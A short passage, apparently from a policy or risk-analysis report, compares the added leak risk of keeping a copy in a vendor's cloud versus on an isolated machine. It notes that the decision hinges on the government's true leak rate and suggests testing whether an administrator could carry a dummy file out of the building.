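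In the example, a copy in the vendor's cloud adds 7.4 points and fails the test, while one on an isolated machine adds about 5 and is a close call. Both would pass easily if the government's true leak rate were a third of the estimate, and both would fail if it were three times the estimate. The officials' decision therefore depends on the leak rate, so it would be worth paying to test whether an administrator could carry a dummy file out of the building.
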